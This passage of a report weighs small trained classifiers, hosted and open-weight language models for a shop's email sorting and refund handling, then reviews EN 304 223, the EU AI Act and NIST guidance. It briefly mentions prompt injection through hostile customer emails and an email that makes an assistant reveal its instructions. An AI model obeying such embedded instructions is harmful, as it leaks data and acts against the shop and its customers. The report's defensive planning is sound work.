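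A narrow model is safer because it can do only one job, but this also makes it harder to adapt. Suppose the shop recalls a phone charger and opens a seventh queue. A language model needs one more sentence of instructions, whereas a trained classifier needs examples of recall emails, which nobody has written yet. A general model can also read photographs, handle a language the shop has never seen and draft replies. Those abilities are worth having when staff read the output before it goes anywhere, but the shop would hardly use them for sorting.

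### How accurate are small trained models?

A general model might still be the better choice for sorting if it made far fewer mistakes. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three small models of a type introduced in 2018 and 2019 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models learned from labelled examples, while the large ones received written instructions, sometimes with a few examples. The scores are F1, averaged over the categories and multiplied by 100.

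| Task | Training examples | Best small model | Best large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Phrases from reviews, positive or negative | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

These training sets are large, but the shop's staff sort 120,000 emails every six months, so the shop has plenty of examples, although staff put some of them in the wrong queue. The large models in the comparison are no longer current, and better ones would probably narrow the gap on news topics.

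Other studies suggest that the type of label matters as much as the size of the model. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted language models matched or beat a trained model at judging sentiment, while trained models beat most of them at sorting texts by topic and genre. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which sorted events from a terrorism database into nine categories, the weakest fine-tuned model was right 72.9% of the time and the best hosted model 65.9%. Examples in the prompts would probably have helped the hosted models, which were given none. The meaning of "positive" is widely understood, but the boundary between two genres or two kinds of attack depends partly on how the people who wrote the labelling rules chose to draw it.

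Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested this explanation most thoroughly in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They replaced the method in each of 24 published papers with Jev, and wrote Jev's questions from the paper's definitions. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original researchers had trained a model on the task's own labels.

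Jev fell short on the other 34 test sets, and for 18 of them the main cause appeared to be a convention that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. The shop will have its own conventions. If staff have always sent emails about damaged gift cards to the accounts queue, a model given only the queue names will send them to the returns queue.

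Writing the conventions down helps less than one might hope. In a follow-up test, adding them to the questions raised the score by 2.5 points, while a full search for better questions, guided by labelled examples, raised it by 14.4. Šuppa and Kopčan measured such improvements as the share of the gap to the original method that they closed:

gap closed = (new score − score from a prompt alone) ÷ (original method's score − score from a prompt alone)

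In a task about the stance of social media posts, the prompt alone scored 60.7, the improved questions 77.0 and the original method 81.2. The improved questions therefore closed 16.3 of the 20.5 points between the prompt alone and the original method, or about 80% of the gap. The next table gives the median over 13 comparisons, each with 500 labelled training examples and a further set for choosing between versions.

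| Method | Gap closed | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|
| Better questions for Jev, with no training of the model | 72% | $1.66 |
| A small model, fine-tuned | 59% | 0.37 processor-hours |
| An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 97% | 1.03 processor-hours |

The fine-tuned open-weight model is clearly the most accurate option, and an hour of training is cheap, but the labels cost more. Each comparison used 876 to 1,500 labels in total, which would cost $438 to $750 at one minute per label and $30 an hour. Small models can also fail badly with so few examples. On one task, a fine-tuned model scored 30.8, while a prompt alone scored 54.4.

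Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and deliberately included hard cases, so "12 of 46" does not predict the result for an ordinary inbox. They also developed their search for better questions partly on the same test data, although it did equally well on five tasks they added later.

Tests on customer messages favour untrained models more. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) tested whether models could recognise that a customer was about to leave for another provider. The six best of 16 decision models had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95, level with the best language model, for at most a fourteenth of its price. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that a small trained classifier was 94.8% accurate on a standard collection of requests to a digital assistant, compared with 91.3% for Jev,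 but Jev was ahead by three points on a mixed set of decisions.

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) warns that results on public test sets may overstate how well the untrained models perform, because the test questions may have been in their training data. Testing on the shop's own emails avoids this problem. The shop can't know in advance whether its queue names are plain enough for a prompt, and Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't predict this from a task's description either. But Jev's median price in their tests was five cents per 1,000 texts, so testing a prompt would cost very little.

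### How far behind are open-weight models?

A team that needs a language model but can't send its data outside has to run an open-weight model and accept some loss of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured that loss in days, by finding when a hosted model had first reached the same score as the open-weight model on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A hosted model had first reached 337 about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

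Other estimates put open-weight models further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability as of May 2026, and six to seven months in hacking skills as of October. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

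For sorting emails or drafting routine replies, even a ten-month lag matters little. But none of these figures measures how well a model resists hostile instructions. The US government's tests of DeepSeek found a far bigger gap in this resistance than a lag of a few months would suggest.

### What it costs to run a model

Providers charge by the token, and a hundred tokens make roughly 75 English words. The shop's emails average 200 tokens, but its program also sends the standing instructions, an order record and three old exchanges. Suppose this comes to 3,000 tokens per email:

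20,000 emails × 3,000 tokens = 60 million tokens a month

60 million tokens × $2 per million = $120 a month

A realistic price for a strong model is $2 per million tokens it reads. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Moonshot charges this for Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI charges it for GPT-6.1 Sol. Both companies charge $10 per million tokens the model writes. At 400 written tokens per email, this adds $80 and brings the total to the shop's $200 budget.

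Now suppose the shop rents a processor at $2 an hour and leaves it on. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent is $1,460. Compared with the $2 input price, it breaks even at:

$1,460 ÷ $2 per million = 730 million tokens a month

That is about 243,000 emails, or twelve times what the shop receives. Somebody also has to install updates, watch the server and fix faults. If this takes 20 hours a month at $60 an hour, the cost rises to $2,660 and the break-even point to 1.33 billion tokens, or 443,000 emails.

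This calculation understates the cost of renting a processor, because it compares a small model with a large one. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1,500 gigabytes. Holding them would require 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost $27,740 a month to rent.

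For sorting, a fairer comparison is with a hosted model that only picks from a list. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens for its decision service and TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents for Jev, with no fee for output (Willison's *Release*, 2026). All 60 million tokens would cost the shop $6 or less. At 10 cents, the $1,460 processor breaks even at 14.6 billion tokens a month, or more than 5,500 every second.

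The shop could run its own model more cheaply. If customers can wait, it could rent the processor for two hours a day, which costs $120 a month before staff time. A small classifier doesn't need that kind of processor. Valdes Gonzalez ran the small models on two ordinary processor cores for $5 to $33 per million texts, while the large models cost $192 to $2,702. For the shop's 20,000 emails a month, the difference is at most $54, which is less than the cost of an hour of a developer's time. A company with 20 million emails a month would save up to $54,000 a month.

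These prices are likely to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the shop's $120 fee would drop to about $9 within a year, and the break-even point for a $1,460 processor would rise from 730 million tokens to 9.5 billion. The fall slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. That rate probably suits email sorting better, since sorting email isn't a new ability for AI, and it would bring the fee down to about $26. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, but also finds that running the newest models is getting more expensive, so a team that always upgrades may never pay less.

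Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. The same progress also lets a rented processor run better models, so the break-even point may move less than the calculation suggests. But staff time isn't getting cheaper nearly as fast, and at $1,200 a month it already makes up almost half of the $2,660.

### An order for the decision

A team that starts by comparing accuracy tends to fall for the best model and then argue about whether the data may leave after all. It is safer to settle the limits first:

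1. Write down which data may not leave and which outcomes are unacceptable. Exclude every route that breaks one of these limits, however cheap or accurate it is.
2. Set a target, then test the simplest remaining route on recent cases and on hostile ones. The simplest route is the one that adds the fewest suppliers, machines and skills.
3. If it misses the target, try the next simplest. If it meets the target, move on only when the expected gain exceeds the added cost.
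4. Record the choice, the test results and what would change the decision.

For email routing, the test should include a classifier trained on the organisation's own labels. *Measure Before You Train* (2026), which compares ways to route one person's multilingual inbox, treats such a classifier as the baseline every other option must beat, because the inbox's owner can produce the labels in an afternoon.

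At this volume, the third step rules out choosing an open-weight model for accuracy alone. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $600 a month to the shop (200 errors at $3 each). Running an open-weight model on an always-on processor costs $2,660 a month with staff time, which is $2,460 more than the hosted model. The hosted model is right 96% of the time, so even a perfect replacement could gain only four points, worth $2,400. A limit on where data may go could still justify the open-weight model.

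For the fourth step, NCSC and its partners ask developers to document a model's training data sources, purpose and limitations. The most useful addition is a list of events that would make the team reconsider its decision, with numbers where possible, because someone reading "if it gets too expensive" next year will interpret it differently.

### Sorting and refunds need different answers

Suppose the shop sets three limits. Order records may not leave, names and addresses may not leave, and no model may decide a payment.

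Every route can sort emails within these limits, if code removes names and addresses before anything goes to a provider. The shop starts with a small classifier because it needs no supplier. It trains the classifier on 10,000 sorted emails, then tests it and a hosted decision model on 500 later ones. The classifier gets 95% right and the decision model 94%. With 500 emails the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the test doesn't show which is more accurate, and the shop picks the classifier because it keeps the emails in-house. The classifier also beats the written rules by seven points, more than the five the shop estimated a model would need to pay for itself.

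The shop's classifier could send the emails it is least sure about to a member of staff or to the decision model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes a small model that sent a text to GPT-3.5 only when its confidence was below 0.5. Together, the two models reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the same arrangement would suit the shop.

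For refunds, the model should only extract an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and code should make the decision. Training a model on thousands of past decisions and letting it approve new refunds would break the third limit, however accurate it was. An unmodified hosted model is good enough for the extraction, since the order records stay in the shop and fine-tuning would mostly teach a format that code already enforces.

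| Job | Choice | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A small classifier that the shop trains | More than 35 errors in a monthly sample of 500, a new queue or language, or the loss of the only person who can retrain it |
| Reading refund claims | An unmodified hosted model, with code applying the policy | A provider that starts keeping the text, a refund limit above $50, or a rise in false claims |
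| Drafting replies | An unmodified hosted model that sees placeholders for personal details, with staff sending every reply | An open-weight model that passes the same tests on a computer the shop already owns, or staff who approve drafts without reading them |

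## What do standards and laws require, and do organisations do it?

So far, the shop has recorded its limits, threats and test results because the records are useful. Standards now call for much the same records, and an EU law will soon require them for some systems, but rarely for uses as ordinary as sorting emails.

### From guidelines to a European Standard

The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and its partners started a series of increasingly formal documents. In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. That April, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification, TS 104 223, that built on both documents. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries took part in the review that turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223,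 in December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 72 provisions under 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of data and models. It places duties on three main groups. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *system operators* deploy or maintain one, and *data custodians* control who may use the data and protect its integrity. The shop would belong to all three groups, because it trains its own classifier, runs it and decides who may read the emails. The standard covers generative AI, but ETSI didn't design it for academics who build systems only for research.

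In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company that claims to meet the standard must meet every requirement that applies to it but may depart from recommendations. A standard is legally binding on a company only if a law makes it compulsory or the company accepts it in a contract. For example, an online marketplace could make EN 304 223 a condition of selling there, and a shop that signed up and then skipped its threat model would breach the contract.

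Six of the standard's provisions matter most for the decisions the shop has made. The first five come from its design phase and the sixth from its development phase.

| Provision | What it asks for | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-1 | When deciding whether to create a system, assess and document the problem, the security risks and the plans for reducing them | A page on misrouted emails, prompt injection and the limits in the refund service |
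| 5.1.2-4 | Assess the AI-specific risks of any external component | Checks on a downloaded model's files and chat template |
| 5.1.2-7 | Investigate any external provider, which should itself follow the standard | The questions about testing, data, versions, notice, breaches and leaving |
| 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage the risks. Threat modelling should include regular reviews and attacks specific to AI | The threat model, and the list of events that reopen it |
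| 5.1.3-1.2 | Manage the risks of functions that the system doesn't need | Blocking image input if the model only has to read text |
| 5.2.3-3 | Repeat evaluations of released models before using them | Testing a hosted model on the shop's own emails, whatever scores the provider publishes |

Provision 5.1.2-1 is stricter than the 2023 guidelines because it requires a thorough, documented assessment. Under the guidelines, developers were supposed to be confident that AI was the most appropriate way to do the task, but they didn't have to show why. The provision is weaker in that it doesn't expressly require a comparison with a solution that doesn't use AI. The shop could comply by describing its misrouted emails, listing the risks of a language model and planning for each one, without noticing that a tracking page would prevent many of the emails. A team can avoid this by including the best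 option without a model in its assessment, along with that option's cost and accuracy.

The provision on threat modelling also has a gap. Its examples of AI-specific attacks are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which are mostly the provider's problem if the shop uses a hosted model. The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, the shop's main concern, but this list omits it, so a team that treated the examples as a checklist would miss it. Another provision does require systems to withstand attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which would cover hostile emails.

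If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they have to tell the system's operators, who have to tell its users. Prompt injection is the most likely example. For the shop, this could mean warning the staff who approve draft replies that instructions in a customer's email may have influenced the draft.

In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the chair of the ETSI committee responsible says the work means organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The standard itself warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, which fits the evidence on prompt injection much better than the chair's claim does.

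### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is legally binding on companies, but its main security duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These are either systems for listed uses or safety components in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

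The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text on risk management, requires a continuous process that lasts for the system's whole life. The provider of a high-risk system has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate the risks in normal use and in foreseeable misuse
3. add any risks that emerge from monitoring the system after release
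4. adopt measures that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, starting with changes to the design.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. Prompt injection can qualify, because good design limits the damage even if it can't prevent every attack. Like EN 304 223, the article doesn't require a comparison with a simpler system. But if the provider can't reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, the system can't comply.

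Providers must also test a system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, and decides before testing that the software may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. If the software wrongly rejects 8% in the test, it fails, and the company can't then raise the limit to 10% to make it pass. Under the article, the provider chooses the threshold, which must suit the system's purpose.

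The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and to protect the system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential data.

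Under Article 15, a system needs an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and should be "as resilient as possible" to errors, but the article gives no figure for either. If 2.7% of prompt injections still get past a provider's defence in testing, the provider can't tell from the article whether that is good enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which are late.

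The delay is one reason the EU postponed the duties. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, set new dates.

| High-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| A listed use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| A system already on the market when its date arrives | When the provider significantly changes the design |
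| A system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design stays the same |

The exemption for existing systems could discourage companies from making them safer. A company that releases its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting these duties until it significantly changes the design. If a safer design would require such a change, the company has a reason to delay it.

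The amendments also reduce duplicated work. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Following EN 304 223 doesn't appear to have the same legal effect. ETSI says the standard is positioned to support the AI Act, but two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards that will underpin the Act. Following EN 304 223 is useful preparation, but it may not be enough to comply with the law.

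If the shop operates in the EU, its assistant for sorting customer emails and drafting replies probably doesn't count as high-risk, but a similar model used to rank job applicants probably would. In either case, the shop has to take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI, as does everyone who provides or uses AI systems in the course of business. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

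### NIST's frameworks

The US has no equivalent law covering AI systems in general, but many organisations use voluntary guidance from NIST. Its best-known document on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), comes closer than EN 304 223 to addressing whether a task needs AI. It makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose.

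The framework also includes an explicit decision about whether development or deployment should proceed. The accompanying playbook, NIST's *Manage*, says that AI may not be the right solution for a business problem and recommends formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits. That is a useful test, but a system can pass it and still be worse than the alternatives. The shop's model, for example, is worth its cost compared with the original rules, but not compared with rules a developer has spent two days improving.

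In 2022, when the framework was still a draft, the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, asked NIST for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all, including how to consider non-AI alternatives. NIST is now revising the framework for other reasons, after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

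NIST is also working on two more detailed documents about security. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, which it says covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and stopping attacks that use AI. Only the part on securing AI systems concerns the design decisions the shop has to make. NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft in November 2026.

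The second is a set of *control overlays*. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls that experts have adapted from a general catalogue to a particular use. NIST plans overlays for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

This arrangement would suit the shop, which could use the predictive AI overlay when it builds the email sorter, add the assistant overlay when it starts using AI to draft replies, and add the single-agent overlay only if it automated refunds. But so far NIST has published only a concept paper and a January 2026 outline of the predictive overlay.

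NIST's web pages for the profile and the overlays have new titles because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The pages are now called *Cyber SI Profile* and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Documents published before the order keep their old names. Despite the new name, the overlays still cover systems as simple as an email sorter.

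### What organisations report doing

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the most widely quoted figures on practice. In its survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. This included 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assess them only once. About a third still had no process, although 87% of respondents considered AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

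The World Economic Forum collected these answers between 25 August and 1 October 2025. It received 873 responses from 99 countries and kept 804 after checking the participants' qualifications. The figures for the comparison year come from the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had only 321 qualified participants, from a pool of 409 in 57 countries.

Chance couldn't explain a rise of 27 points if both groups were random samples, because the margins of error would be about three percentage points for the 64% and five for the 37%. But the participants weren't a random sample of businesses. They included senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from the public sector and civil society, who probably pay more attention to security than the average employer. The survey also more than doubled in size between the two editions, so some of the rise may come from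 a change in who answered. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and 64% is likely too high for small businesses.

An organisation could also easily answer yes to the question, whether its process is a month of hostile testing or a five-minute form, and whether or not that process has ever stopped anyone from deploying a tool. The question didn't cover whether the organisation had considered a solution without AI or built a threat model. Asking how many proposed AI tools the organisation rejected or restricted last year, and why, would reveal more.

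These figures can't show whether EN 304 223 or the AI Act's high-risk duties have changed anything, because the survey closed two months before ETSI adopted the standard and the duties don't apply yet.

### Do the duties produce more than paperwork?

Critics argue that requirements like these mostly produce documents. A team can choose a language model first and write the assessment for provision 5.1.2-1 afterwards, and nobody reading it could tell. Small organisations feel the cost most. Spending half an hour on each of the standard's 72 provisions, at $60 an hour, would cost the shop $2,160, more than the $1,800 a month its model was expected to save after costs.

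The EU has partly accepted the complaint. In its 2026 regulation, it acknowledges that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but attributes this to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities, not to the duties themselves. The regulation lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and restates that companies may add AI risks to their existing risk management. The EU also defends the duties by arguing that AI systems have problems, such as unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, that other product laws don't address.

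A better reply is that some of the duties force a team to find something out or to commit itself in advance. If the UK Home Office had decided beforehand to investigate any cheating detector that cast suspicion on more than 10% of English tests, the tool that did so for 97% would have triggered an investigation before officials cancelled any visas because of it. Repeating a provider's evaluations can also produce an unwelcome result that somebody then has to explain. A team can much more easily write a general description of the system's risks without learning anything.

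Neither side has much evidence about outcomes, since EN 304 223 is only a year old and no published study appears to compare security incidents at organisations that follow it with those at similar organisations that don't. Until one does, it makes sense to judge each duty by whether it could change a decision. By that test, setting thresholds in advance, limiting permissions and testing released models are clearly worth the effort. The security newsletter for staff that the standard recommends is harder to justify in a small organisation.

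The shop's bill should also be well below $2,160, because its threat model, test results and table of choices already cover most of what the six design and testing provisions require. Some of the remaining provisions are cheap and useful, such as the one requiring a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. This could be a short web page with an email address that a member of staff checks every day. A customer who discovers that an oddly worded email makes the assistant reveal its instructions could then report it there.
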